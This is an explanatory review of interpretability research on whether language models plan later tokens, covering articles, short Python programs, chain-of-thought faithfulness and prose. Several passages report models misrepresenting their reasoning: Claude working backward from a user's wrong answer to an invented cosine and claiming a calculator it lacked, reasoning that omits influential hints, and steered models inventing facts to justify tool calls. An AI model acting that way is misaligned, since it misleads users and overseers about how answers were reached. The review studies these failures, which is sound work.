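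The two nouns in each pair take different articles, so the experiment doesn't show whether the vector changes the noun or the article first. The vector might make "an" more likely, and once the model had written "an", "heart" would be an unlikely continuation. Steering between "eye" and "ear" would help separate these possibilities, because the noun should change while the article stays the same.

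Maar and colleagues checked for this problem in a smaller experiment on "is" and "are" with Gemma 3 27B. In one prompt, the question is about 7 keys, 4 of which were lost, and the answer begins "Now there". Steering at the question mark toward the answer "1" made the model write "is" in 93 percent of samples and "1" in 58 percent. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1". So the steering vector must have carried information about the number, not only the verb.

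Steering worked unusually well on this question, however. Across the ten test questions whose answer was 3, it produced "is" only 9.4 percent of the time and "1" only 9 percent. If the question about keys was among them, it accounts for nearly all the cases of "is". Steering in the other direction, from "1" to "3", changed the verb to "are" in 52.8 percent of samples but never changed the number to 3, as one would expect if the model can choose the verb separately from the number.

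### Why 1B models respond but often choose the wrong article

Maar and colleagues found shifts in the choice of article in models with just 1 billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen found that models reliably succeeded with "an" only at 14 billion. These findings are compatible because an upcoming noun can influence the choice of article without determining it.

Suppose that a small model's general preference *b* is −3 and the expected noun contributes *e* = 2. If "a" and "an" are the only options, the probability of "an" is

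$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{1}}\approx 27\%,$$

where the *e* in the fractions is the mathematical constant. Without the noun, *d* would be −3 and the probability about 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how changing the noun could shift the share of "an" in sampled answers considerably, even though "a" remained the model's first choice every time. A test that records only the first choice would show no success at all.

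Hanna and Ameisen's feature counts suggest that the noun's contribution grows with model size. In sentences that needed "an", the two smallest Qwen-3 models seldom had any active noun features. The 4B and 8B models had many when they chose correctly but notably fewer when they failed. The 14B model had many in both cases. The middle-sized models therefore seem to fail at least partly because the noun's features aren't active enough, which would explain why multiplying those features by five helped.

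The prompts also differed. Maar and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of three small models could answer, and they showed every model two finished answers, "a bicycle" and "an airplane". Hanna and Ameisen gave one randomly chosen example, which would have contained "a" about 77 percent of the time. This imbalance may have strengthened the smaller models' tendency to write "a".

Kim and Lee's results for small models need a similar qualification, because they kept only passages in which the model correctly predicted both the article and the word after it. They still collected 50,000 passages with "an" for each model, including Gemma 3 1B. A model of that size can evidently choose "an" in many ordinary contexts, so the task or the model family probably contributed to the complete failure of the smallest Qwen-3 models.

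### Planning one word ahead

When the 14B model reaches "is" in the accountant sentence, the article is the next token and the noun is the one after it, which is the shortest distance that Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning allows. In the question-answering test, the relevant activity appears a few tokens earlier, at the end of the question. But the prompt supplies everything up to the start of the answer, so the article is still the only word that the model has to choose to fit the upcoming noun.

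Training also rewards this kind of planning directly. To predict the next token well in a context *c*, a model needs to estimate

$$P(\text{an}\mid c)=\sum_{w\in V}P(\text{an},w\mid c),$$

where *V* is the set of words that begin with a vowel sound. It can't do this accurately without some information about which words are likely to come next. A model could therefore learn to look one word ahead purely because this improves its prediction of the current word. The sum doesn't require a single planned noun either. A model could favour "an" because "accountant" and "auditor" are both likely, and none of these experiments measured how many nouns were active together.

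Still, planning may bring little benefit during training. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model in training always continues from the real text, so if it wrongly predicts "a", it still predicts the noun after the correct "an". They suggest that models learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways to improve their predictions, and that training models on their own output might encourage more planning.

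The evidence that the 14B model plans backward is clearer here than in couplets, because only one article is correct and the features that affect it represent a particular noun. The same model seldom prepared for its rhymes, so its ability to fit an article to a noun doesn't seem to extend to whole lines. Gemma 2 9B also uses different attention heads for the two tasks. The two that carry its rhymes contribute little when it answers questions, where a head in layer 39 matters more. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common patterns that matter most to their predictions.

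## Writing short programs

In code, as with "a" and "an", a small early choice can depend on what comes later, sometimes over a greater distance. In Python, `sorted(marks)` sorts a list of pairs by the first item in each pair. Sorting by the second item requires an extra argument, as in `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. After "marks", a model has to choose between a closing bracket and a comma, and the right choice depends on an index that comes eight tokens after the comma. Researchers can also run the code to see whether a changed program still works.

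Nainani and colleagues found only improvisation in a couplet written by the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They also looked for planning in programs written by the same model.

### Two criteria

They used the same sparse autoencoders as for the couplet. Suppose that the model is about to write the token $y_n$ and will later write $y_m$. A feature *f* in layer *l*, active at an earlier position *t*, counts as planning for $y_m$ if it meets two criteria:

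1. *Future-token encoding.* The feature promotes $y_m$. To check this, the researchers convert the vector that the feature adds to the residual stream, $W_l[f]$, directly into token scores and see whether $y_m$ is near the top (among the first ten in their examples).
2. *Precursor influence.* Subtracting $\alpha W_l[f]$ from the residual stream at position *t* changes $y_n$, changes at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$, and removes $y_m$ from the output.

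In the sorting example, $y_n$ is the comma and $y_m$ is the "1". A feature that promotes "1" but affects the program only immediately before the "1" would count as improvisation. The researchers leave a case undecided if steering turns the output into nonsense, or if $y_m$ already appears in the prompt, because the model may only be copying it.

The second criterion is weaker than Hanna and Ameisen's condition for backward planning, because it requires that the earlier tokens change but not that the original tokens made $y_m$ possible or more likely.

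### Narrowing the search

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and each autoencoder has 16,384 features, so a text of 100 tokens offers about 43 million combinations of layer, feature and position. The researchers narrow these down in four steps:

1. They find the circuit for $y_n$. They estimate how much each active feature contributes to this token and keep the smallest set that recovers at least 60 percent of the original prediction when they set all other features to zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
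2. They keep only features that promote a token the model goes on to write.
3. They group features that promote the same later token into clusters, with about 50 members on average, and steer against each cluster as a whole.
4. If a cluster passes, they work backward through the positions where it is active to find the earliest feature whose suppression still removes $y_m$.

They then repeat the steering test just before $y_m$ to identify improvisation.

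### Sorting by the second value

The prompt asked for a function that sorts a list of tuples, such as ('English', 88), by the second value, and included three tests. Gemma wrote a description of the function and then `return sorted(marks`, which it normally continued with `, key=lambda x: x[1])`. When the researchers suppressed the cluster for "1" with a coefficient of −80, the model wrote a closing bracket instead and ended the function. The shortened program runs but sorts the subjects alphabetically instead of by mark, so it fails the tests.

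The researchers conclude that the model writes the comma because it is planning to write "1". This is plausible, since the comma is needed only if the function sorts by something other than the first item. The model also can't have copied the "1", because none of the marks in the prompt contains that digit.

But the "1" no longer fits once the model has closed the bracket, so any intervention that replaced the comma with a bracket would also have removed the "1". The interpretation of the result therefore depends entirely on why the comma changed. The features may represent the word "second", which appears in both the prompt and the model's description of the function. In that case, suppressing them would disrupt the model's use of the instruction, whether or not it had already chosen a later token.

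Patching could test this more cleanly. An experimenter could write a second prompt that asks for sorting by the first value, for which `sorted(marks)` is enough. They could then copy the activity at "sorted", where the pipeline found the earliest feature for "1", from that run into the original one. If the model then wrote a closing bracket instead of a comma, it must use information stored at that word to choose between them. An experimenter could also suppress the features for "1" and inject those for "2". If these features represent the coming index, the model should keep the comma and write `x[2]`.

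### Two more programs

In another task, the model had to form the largest number from a list of digits, for example 321 from 1, 2 and 3. It began with `digits.sort()` and then joined the digits from last to first. Just before the model wrote "digits", a feature in layer 17 was promoting "sort". When the "sort" cluster was suppressed, the model wrote a loop that finds the largest single digit, which would return 3 in this example.

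This is the most convincing of the three published examples. The steered program is complete and sensible, and the feature is active after the model has processed the whole task. But only a dot separates "digits" from "sort", so the lookahead is barely longer than in the "an accountant" example.

The third task was to compute the *n*th tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid *n* layers high. The model normally wrote the correct formula, `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`. When the researchers suppressed features for the "2", it instead wrote the incorrect `tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1`.

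The pipeline traced the plan for "2" back to a first-layer feature at the word "find", in "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". That feature can't represent a plan for this formula, because at "find" the model has not yet reached the words that name the function, and the feature would be equally active in any prompt with the same opening. Suppressing it may well change the program, but this example shows that a feature can pass both criteria without being part of a plan.

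The paper's main text gives the suppressed token in this example as "2", but its appendix gives it as "1". If the appendix is right, the example fails the researchers' test, because the steered program still contains "1".

### Thirteen tasks out of 60

The tasks come from Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a collection of 974 short Python exercises with tests. Nainani and colleagues analysed the first 60 that the instruction-tuned model solved, and classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They did not break down the other 36, which presumably include many undecided cases.

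Planning therefore accounts for 22 percent of all tasks, or 54 percent of the classified ones. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the model plans. The model also switched between planning and improvisation within a single program, sometimes from one token to the next, so one label per task hides much of the variation.

### How easily could a feature pass by accident?

The first criterion is easy to meet by chance. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. If each of 25,000 features promoted ten tokens at random, each token would be promoted by about one feature on average, and a program contains many later tokens that could match. Common tokens such as "1" are probably promoted by far more features. The researchers acknowledge that some features passed both criteria even though only one of their top ten tokens appeared later and the others seemed unrelated to the task.

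Digits are especially ambiguous. A feature that promotes "1" might be involved in list positions, expressions such as *n* + 1, or returning the number 1. Even features that promote programming keywords may be unrelated to code. Jacopin searched 2.5 million transcoder features for the base model and found only false positives.

Most of the evidence must therefore come from the second criterion, which depends on strong steering. In one undecided case, a coefficient of −80, the same as in the sorting example, made the model produce lines of stray quotation marks. In another, −100 made it repeat "the" endlessly. The researchers excluded such outputs, but milder damage would be harder to recognise. In all three published examples, the steered code is simpler than the original: a closed bracket, a short recursive call and a search for the largest digit. A slightly disrupted model might write simpler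 code even if the steering had not removed a plan.

Nainani and colleagues don't report a control using random features, like the one in Hanna and Ameisen's article experiments. Steering against random clusters at the same strength would show how often all three changes happen by chance. The choice of strength also matters, since the most effective strength in Jacopin's rhyme experiments varied 25-fold across combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme.

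### Plans without a particular token

The pipeline can also miss plans. It searches only a circuit that may leave up to 40 percent of the original prediction unexplained, and the autoencoders cover only MLP outputs, as in the couplet test.

The focus on tokens is a more basic limitation. A programmer's plan is often a method, such as "sort the digits first" or "use a formula instead of recursion". A feature for such a method might activate other features without directly promoting a particular token, and would then fail the first criterion. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for selecting noun features also considers which texts activate a feature, so it could find one that is active on many kinds of sorting code.

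Tokens are also a poor measure of whether a plan persists after steering. If steering changed `digits.sort()` to `sorted(digits)`, the token "sort" could disappear even though the program still sorted the digits. An experimenter could instead compare what the programs do. Suppressing a plan to sort should produce programs that don't sort the digits by any method.

### Before and after instruction tuning

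Nainani and colleagues also gave the 24 classified tasks to the base model. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. Six failures spread at random over the 24 tasks would all be planning tasks only about 1.3 percent of the time, so the difference is probably real.

The cause is less clear. The tuned model has a perfect score because the researchers selected only tasks that it solved. The planning tasks may also be harder. When a model is unsure what to write, steering can change its choice more easily, and the base model is more likely to make a mistake.

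In the task about the largest number, the pipeline found features for "max" in the base model where it found features for "sort" in the tuned model. Suppressing the sorting plan made the tuned model write the same failed program as the base model.

In the tetrahedral task, the base model had features for both "2" and "-", and it wrote the wrong formula, 1 + 2(*n* − 1). Suppressing the "-" features made it write the correct one. The researchers describe this as two competing plans, which would make them parallel candidates. But the wrong formula contains both "2" and "-", so both sets of features could belong to it. As with "habit" in Claude's couplet, the model might have computed the correct formula only after the intervention.

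The researchers conclude from these comparisons that instruction tuning improves a model's choice of plan but doesn't create the ability to plan. The two examples fit that view, but they can't show how much of the gap between the models is due to better choices of plan.

### Larger models and longer programs

The MBPP programs are only a few lines long, and Gemma 2 2B is small. Studies from 2026 have examined larger models and much longer coding work, but they used probes instead of causal tests.

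Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, studied two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (35 billion parameters) and Laguna-XS.2. The models worked as agents that read, edited and tested real codebases, with a median of 52 steps per attempt. Across 22,714 attempts, the researchers trained probes on the residual stream to predict properties of the program, such as whether it passed its tests.

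The researchers measured the probes' accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, where 0.5 is chance. For Laguna, probes predicting whether the current program was correct had an AUC of about 0.77 on one benchmark and 0.82 on the other. AUC fell to 0.55 and 0.65 for the program 25 steps later, and was still slightly above chance for the program 50 steps later. The researchers call how far ahead the probes can predict the model's "latent programming horizon".

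The probes may not be detecting plans for future edits. The agents made only 3.5 edits per attempt on average, so the program often stayed the same for many steps. A probe that reads the program's current state can therefore also predict its state a little later. A probe could also learn to recognise difficult tasks, which would explain why some accuracy remained after 50 steps. Silva and colleagues note that their results don't show that the agents use this information, and they leave steering experiments to future work.

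Task difficulty could also explain a result in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026). Di Cicco predicted whether a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's code for 444 programming tasks would pass its tests, using only the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. The AUC was 0.881, or 0.842 after removing the linear effect of prompt length. But the tasks ranged from easy to hard and Di Cicco did not control for difficulty, so the activations could represent how hard a task is without containing a planned solution.

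There is some reason to expect features in code that help mainly with later tokens. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces how training produces features that don't help to predict the next token. Because later positions can attend to earlier ones, training to reduce errors on later tokens also changes what the model computes at earlier positions. In a pretrained language model, the features with the most and the least influence on later tokens both tended to relate to formal subjects such as code. Some code features therefore seem to help with later tokens, while others have unusually little effect on them. A feature can also influence later tokens without the model having chosen a particular token or method in advance.

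## Working backward from a suggested answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. These steps can lead to the answer, but an answer the model already has can also shape the steps that seem to justify it. Lindsey and colleagues found a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a user's suggested answer determined a number in the middle of a calculation. They count this case and the "rabbit" couplet as examples of the model working backward from a goal.

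### A cosine the model can't calculate

The prompt began "What is `floor(5*cos(23423))`?", where "floor" means rounding down to an integer. It went on, "I worked it out by hand and got 4, but want to be sure", and ended with "Think step by step but be brief."

Claude first explained that a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so multiplying it by 5 gives a number between −5 and 5, and defined "floor". It then wrote that cos(23423) is about 0.8, that 5 times this is about 4, and that the user's answer was therefore correct.

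Anthropic's summary for general readers describes the suggested answer as incorrect. If the angle is in radians, as is usual, the cosine is about 0.755 and the answer is 3. If it is in degrees, the answer is 4, but the cosine is about 0.92, so Claude's value of 0.8 is wrong in both cases.

The source of the 0.8 becomes clear when one does the calculation in reverse. If *x* is the cosine, the answer 4 requires

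$$\lfloor 5x\rfloor=4\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 4\le 5x<5\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 0.8\le x<1.$$

Any value in this range would do. The easiest one to find comes from ignoring the rounding and solving 5*x* = 4, which gives *x* = 4/5 = 0.8. The attribution graph for the digit after "0." follows this route:

1. Features for "4" come from the user's suggested answer. Features for "5" come from the question and from Claude's own phrase "Multiplying this by 5".
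2. Together with features for dividing by 5, they activate features for the result of 4/5.
3. Those features activate others that promote "8" as the next token.

Normally, "8" had a probability of 67 percent at this point and "9" had 13 percent. The researchers suppressed each of the five main groups of features in turn, setting it to −5 times its usual activity. Each time, "8" was no longer the most likely token. In three experiments "4" replaced it, with a probability of 80 to 97 percent, as one would expect if the model used the suggested answer without dividing it. In another, the most likely token was "3".

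In the remaining experiment, the digit was "9", at 45 percent. A cosine of 0.9 would still give the user's answer of 4, since 5 × 0.9 is 4.5, which is rounded down. Because the digit can change without changing the final answer, the intermediate value alone is an imperfect measure of whether the suggestion still has an effect.

### The same digit from three different calculations

The researchers also asked for the same cosine without suggesting an answer. Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and gave the cosine as −0.8939 and the final answer as −5. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for whether it is true. They can't rule out a calculation that their method misses. For example, the model might favour certain digits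 because cosines of random angles are most often close to 1 or −1.

A third prompt replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64 and again suggested the answer 4. Claude correctly wrote 0.8. In this graph, features for "64" and for taking a square root activated features for the square root of 64, and these promoted "8". The researchers describe this reasoning as faithful, meaning that the written step matches the calculation inside the model.

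All three replies have "8" as the first decimal digit, so a reader couldn't tell the three calculations apart from that digit. Changing the suggested answer does separate the two prompts that contain one. With the cosine, Claude's intermediate value changed to match:

| Suggested answer | Cosines that would give it | Cosine that Claude wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 to just under 0.6 | 0.4 |
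| 1 | 0.2 to just under 0.4 | 0.2 |

With the square root, Claude always arrived at 4. When the user suggested 1, it pointed out the mismatch, repeated the calculation and kept its own answer.

These runs are strong evidence that the suggestion determined the cosine, even if the graph is wrong. The graph indicates that the model calculated the cosine by division. But the evidence comes from a handful of prompts that the researchers call somewhat artificial and analysed with a clear guess about what they would find. They can't say why the model used the suggestion in one case and not the other, because the graph doesn't explain attention. They conjecture that features related to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, may play a part.

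### Is this the same mechanism as in the couplet?

In the couplet, the model had to come up with "rabbit" itself, and the word existed only in its internal activity until the end of the line. Here the target is in the prompt and the multiplication by 5 is also in the text, so the model only has to fill the gap in "5 × ? = 4". A model could do that without representing a word that the text doesn't yet contain. The calculation is "backward" in the arithmetical sense that dividing by 5 undoes the next written step, and nothing in the couplet's graph resembles that inverse operation.

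The case closely fits one half of Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning, because the "4" features cause the model to write "0.8", the value that makes "4" the correct result of the next step. The other half, that the representation of "4" causes the later "4", is harder to establish. Once Claude has written 0.8, ordinary multiplication gives 4 whether or not the suggestion still has any influence. An experimenter could let Claude write 0.8, then change the activity at the suggested answer from "4" to "2", and see whether Claude still writes 4 on the next line.

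Because the steps are visible, anyone can also check that 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 lead to 4, 2 and 1, while it is hard to say how well "like" prepares for "rabbit". This case is therefore cleaner evidence than the couplet that earlier text fits a later target, but weaker evidence that the model can set a target of its own.

In both cases, a representation of where the text should end up influences an earlier token, but so far there is little reason to think that the mechanism is the same. Lindsey and colleagues name no feature that does the same job in both. One graph has features for rhymes and words at a line break, while the other has features for numbers and arithmetic. If the cases have a component in common, it may be in the attention heads that retrieve the target. One could test this directly by disabling the heads that fetch "4" and checking whether the couplet also gets worse.

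### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Well before anyone drew such a graph, behavioural studies had found that a model's written reasoning can omit outside influences on its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the right answer was always "(A)". This pattern heavily influenced the explanations the models then wrote, but the models systematically failed to mention it.

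*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports similar tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, two reasoning models trained to write long chains of thought before answering. The researchers added hints to the questions, some correct and some deliberately wrong. In one example, Claude answered D to the original question and C when the question included a hint, and its reasoning didn't mention the hint.

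These experiments show that something influenced the answer and that the reasoning omitted it, but they can't show when the model settled on its answer. A hint might fix the answer before the first step, so that all the reasoning is directed toward it, or it might bias each step slightly until the reasoning reaches that answer. To tell these apart, researchers have to look at the model's activity before the reasoning begins.

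### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each question had two possible answers, and the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". They trained a probe on the model's activations at the final colon to predict the answer the model would give after its reasoning.

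How well the probe worked depended on how much the reasoning helped. The results for Gemma 2 9B show the pattern, with the probe's accuracy given as AUC (0.5 is chance):

| Task | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
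| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe was almost perfect on tasks the model could answer just as well without reasoning. It was least accurate on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, and its AUC on that task was only 0.69 to 0.78 for the other four models. The model evidently does some of the work on those questions while it writes.

A high score doesn't prove that the model has committed to an answer. Cox and colleagues think their probes pick up general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, rather than a representation of "my answer is no". A model that has just processed a sentence about Napoleon's telephone would probably represent it as impossible whether or not it was about to write anything.

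In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), Gemma 3 4B received a question that required two facts, a country and its capital. The Jacobian lens lists words that the model's internal activity tends to promote, now or later. At the question mark, it ranked "Canberra" first from layer 25 of 34 onward. The model had not yet written "Australia", the step that was supposed to lead to "Canberra". *MicroLens* changed nothing inside the model in this example, so the example doesn't show that the later answer depended on this early activity.

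Reasoning models have given similar results when choosing an action. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Before the first word of reasoning, the probe had an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of tasks. It did worse about 5 percent of the way into the reasoning but recovered by the end. The early and late predictions agreed more than 80 percent of the time. Where they differed, the reasoning may have changed the decision, or the early prediction may have been wrong. The prompt also lists the available tools, so the probe may partly detect whether one of them suits the request.

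Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, found a task in which a probe could not read the answer in advance. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles that required it to apply rules to narrow down several candidate answers. The model solved 98.7 percent of them with written reasoning, but a probe at the end of the prompt identified the final answer 17.8 percent of the time, about the same as chance (18 percent).

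Han and colleagues also found a problem with probes applied during the reasoning. Sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer, the probe's accuracy was still at chance. One token before, it was 85.7 percent, so the probe may have been detecting the next word rather than a decision. To check, they looked at places where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. There, a probe identified the wrong candidate 96.6 percent of the time, but the final answer only 22.1 percent of the time.

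This objection doesn't apply to Cox and colleagues' probes, which read the activity long before the answer appears. It also doesn't hold for Han and colleagues' test of Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode on general-knowledge questions, where the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. The model, task and type of probe all differed between the two experiments, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result. Models can often answer knowledge questions without reasoning, which would fit the pattern in the table.

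### Steering the answer and watching the reasoning

Cox and colleagues also used the direction their probes had found to steer the models from "yes" to "no" or the reverse. This changed more answers than random vectors of the same length did. The random vectors' effect levelled off at about 50 percent of answers, as one would expect if a disrupted model guesses between two options.

The steered models often invented support for the new answer. On one sports question, a model reasoned from a true statement before steering. When steered toward "yes", it wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence in the question was plausible. In other cases, a steered model stated correct facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

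The invented facts resemble Claude's 0.8, because in both cases the model wrote a false step that fits the answer. But the researchers added the vector at every token after the prompt, including those of the final answer, so it could have changed the reasoning and the answer separately. The cases where the model stated correct facts but reached the wrong conclusion suggest that the vector sometimes acted on the answer directly. In the one reasoning model they tried, the probe had some success, but steering rarely changed the answer.

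Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with reasoning models. At the highest strength, steering reversed between 11 and 79 percent of decisions about tools, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the direction. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one example, a user asked to hear "Baby Shark", and the only available tool was for setting the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play music, but under steering it produced reasoning that ended with setting the volume to 100.

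That kind of justification was common. On one set of tasks, steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62 of 100 cases where it otherwise would not have. Two other language models classified the reasoning in these 62 cases and agreed on 58. In 53 of those 58, they classified Qwen3-4B's reasoning as using invented facts, values or wishes of the user to support the call.

Here too, the steering continued while the model reasoned. Steering at the same strength reversed 18 to 29 percent of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning off and 26 to 62 percent with reasoning on. If the reasoning had no effect on a decision the model had already made, we would expect similar rates. The reasoning may amplify an early push toward one choice, or the vector may have more tokens to act on. Steering only the last token of the prompt would help distinguish between these explanations, and it would be a much better test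 of whether the early activity sets the answer.

### When the written reasoning changes the answer

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more direct test of whether an answer depends on the text before it. The researchers altered the written reasoning, for instance by inserting a mistake, and checked whether the model's answer changed. How often the answer changed varied with the task and model size.

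Cox and colleagues used two versions of this test on questions that their models had answered correctly. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20 percent of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B on sports, where 52 percent changed. So for most combinations, the models could usually reach the same answer without their reasoning.

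Replacing the reasoning with a misleading version had a larger effect. On the anachronisms task, it changed more than half of the answers in all five models, even though reasoning helped least on this task and the probes could predict the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began. Such changes may be rare in normal use, because the model writes the reasoning itself and its early answer can influence what it writes.

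Reasoning contributes more on harder tasks. On the rule puzzles of Han and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 18 percent, roughly chance, when it had to answer directly, and 51 percent with written reasoning.

Written reasoning may contribute to a model's answer through more than its words. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) tested this on arithmetic problems with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The experiment copied the activity at a single token of the written reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. The second run often produced the correct answer, sometimes even when the original reasoning had ended in a wrong one. The activity at a reasoning token can therefore carry a better solution than the text around it, and the model may still answer wrongly if it doesn't use that information.

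## Ordinary prose: how much of the coming text can be read or changed in advance

A rhyme, a grammatical rule or a suggested answer gives a model a reason to choose a later word in advance. Most prose has no such constraint. After "One day, a girl named Mia went for a walk", a story can continue in thousands of ways, and a model could write a good one even if it chose each word only on reaching it. If models generally plan ahead, ordinary prose should show signs of it too.

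### Stored for later, or useful by accident

Two early studies, on models that are small by current standards, framed this question. In the later one, *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked why a model's activity at one token contains information about later tokens. One explanation is *pre-caching*, in which the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but will help predict later ones. The other is *breadcrumbs*, in which whatever helps predict the next token also happens to be useful later.

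Ordinary training leaves room for both. If $\ell_j$ is the prediction error at position *j*, and $\theta_i$ stands for the model's weights as it uses them at position *i*, then training adjusts the weights according to

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j.$$

The terms with *j* = *i* improve the prediction at position *i*. The terms with *j* > *i* change the computation at position *i* to improve later predictions, so these are the terms that encourage pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained models without them, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, but training has not adjusted the computation there to help later predictions. If it predicts text much worse than an ordinary model, pre-caching must matter.

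They first built an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer transformer received a random number $x_n$ and a switch. With the switch off, it had to return $x_n$. With the switch on, it had to return

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i}),$$

which depends on the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for so small a model. It is easier to compute $\sin(10x_n)$ as soon as $x_n$ arrives, although this doesn't help with the current output, and to add up the stored values later.

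Probes showed that the ordinary model did this. After the first layer, each position contained the sine of its own number, and after the second layer it also contained the sines of earlier positions' numbers. A linear probe can't work out the sine from the number, so the model must have computed it. The model computed the sines even in a version where the switch was on only 1 percent of the time and each sine had about a 90 percent chance of never being needed. Its scaled error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

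Natural text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on passages of 64 tokens. The prediction error was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier positions had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit of context. Another version, which used the ordinary model's activations at earlier positions and was trained only to predict the next token, had an error of 3.26. This suggests that the ordinary model gives up almost no accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones. At this size, breadcrumbs explain most of what later positions use.

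The difference between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the researchers no longer considered it negligible in the largest. These models had already gone through ordinary training, so myopic training had to undo its effects with limited data. The difference may therefore overstate how much worse the models would perform if trained myopically from the start. The passages were again 64 tokens long, too short to show preparation for anything further ahead.

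Pre-caching can happen without planning. The stored sines are inputs to a later calculation, and none of them represents a target output. A planned word can also be a breadcrumb, because its features can help the model choose the next token. In the sentence about financial records, the "accountant" features help Qwen-3 choose "an" as the next token. This is the clearest case of backward planning in those models, and myopic training could in principle produce it.

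### Reading the next few tokens

In the other early study, *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured how much information about the coming text a single position contains in GPT-J-6B, a model from 2021. They took the activity at one layer and one token, such as "in" at the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in", and inserted it into the model while it processed unrelated text. If the model then wrote "New York City", the inserted activity must have carried information about more than the next token.

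This worked best when the unrelated text was a learned prompt, a set of ten vectors tuned to bring out such information. With it, the researchers correctly predicted the token after the next one about 48 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a baseline that used only the frequencies of token pairs.

Two features of the method inflate the result. The researchers tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. They also supplied the tokens in between, so the model had "New" as input when predicting "York". Linear maps, which did not receive those tokens, predicted the target token after ordinary lower-case words 21 to 26 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the learned prompt at the same layer.

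The accuracy also depended heavily on how predictable the text was. Where GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30 percent, the method was right 26 percent of the time. Where the probability was above 90 percent, it was right 95 percent of the time. A model's next-token probabilities already imply probabilities for the token after that:

$$P(x_{t+2}\mid c)=\sum_w P(w\mid c)\,P(x_{t+2}\mid c,w),$$

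where *c* is the text so far and *w* runs over the possible next tokens. If one *w* is almost certain, the sum has only one important term. *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* (2025) uses this to explain why larger models are better at predicting several tokens ahead, even though their training covered only the next one: they concentrate their probability on fewer continuations. Better prediction of later tokens in larger models is therefore not, by itself, a sign that they plan more.

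Ma and Rui ran a similar test on newer models, as a control for their work on couplets. They had the models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, and trained linear probes at every layer to predict the token *k* places ahead. A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, the probes did no better than a baseline using only token frequency, in any layer of the three models shown. The probes did far better on the couplets, where the rhyming word was also about eight tokens from the line break on average.

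So the models don't seem to routinely represent specific upcoming words. The test could still miss other kinds of plans. It averages over all positions, so a plan that forms only at the start of a sentence would hardly affect the result. It also checks only for exact tokens, and a model could represent that a story is about to turn sad before settling on any of the words. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the distance at which activity is informative depends on the task, so eight tokens isn't a general limit.

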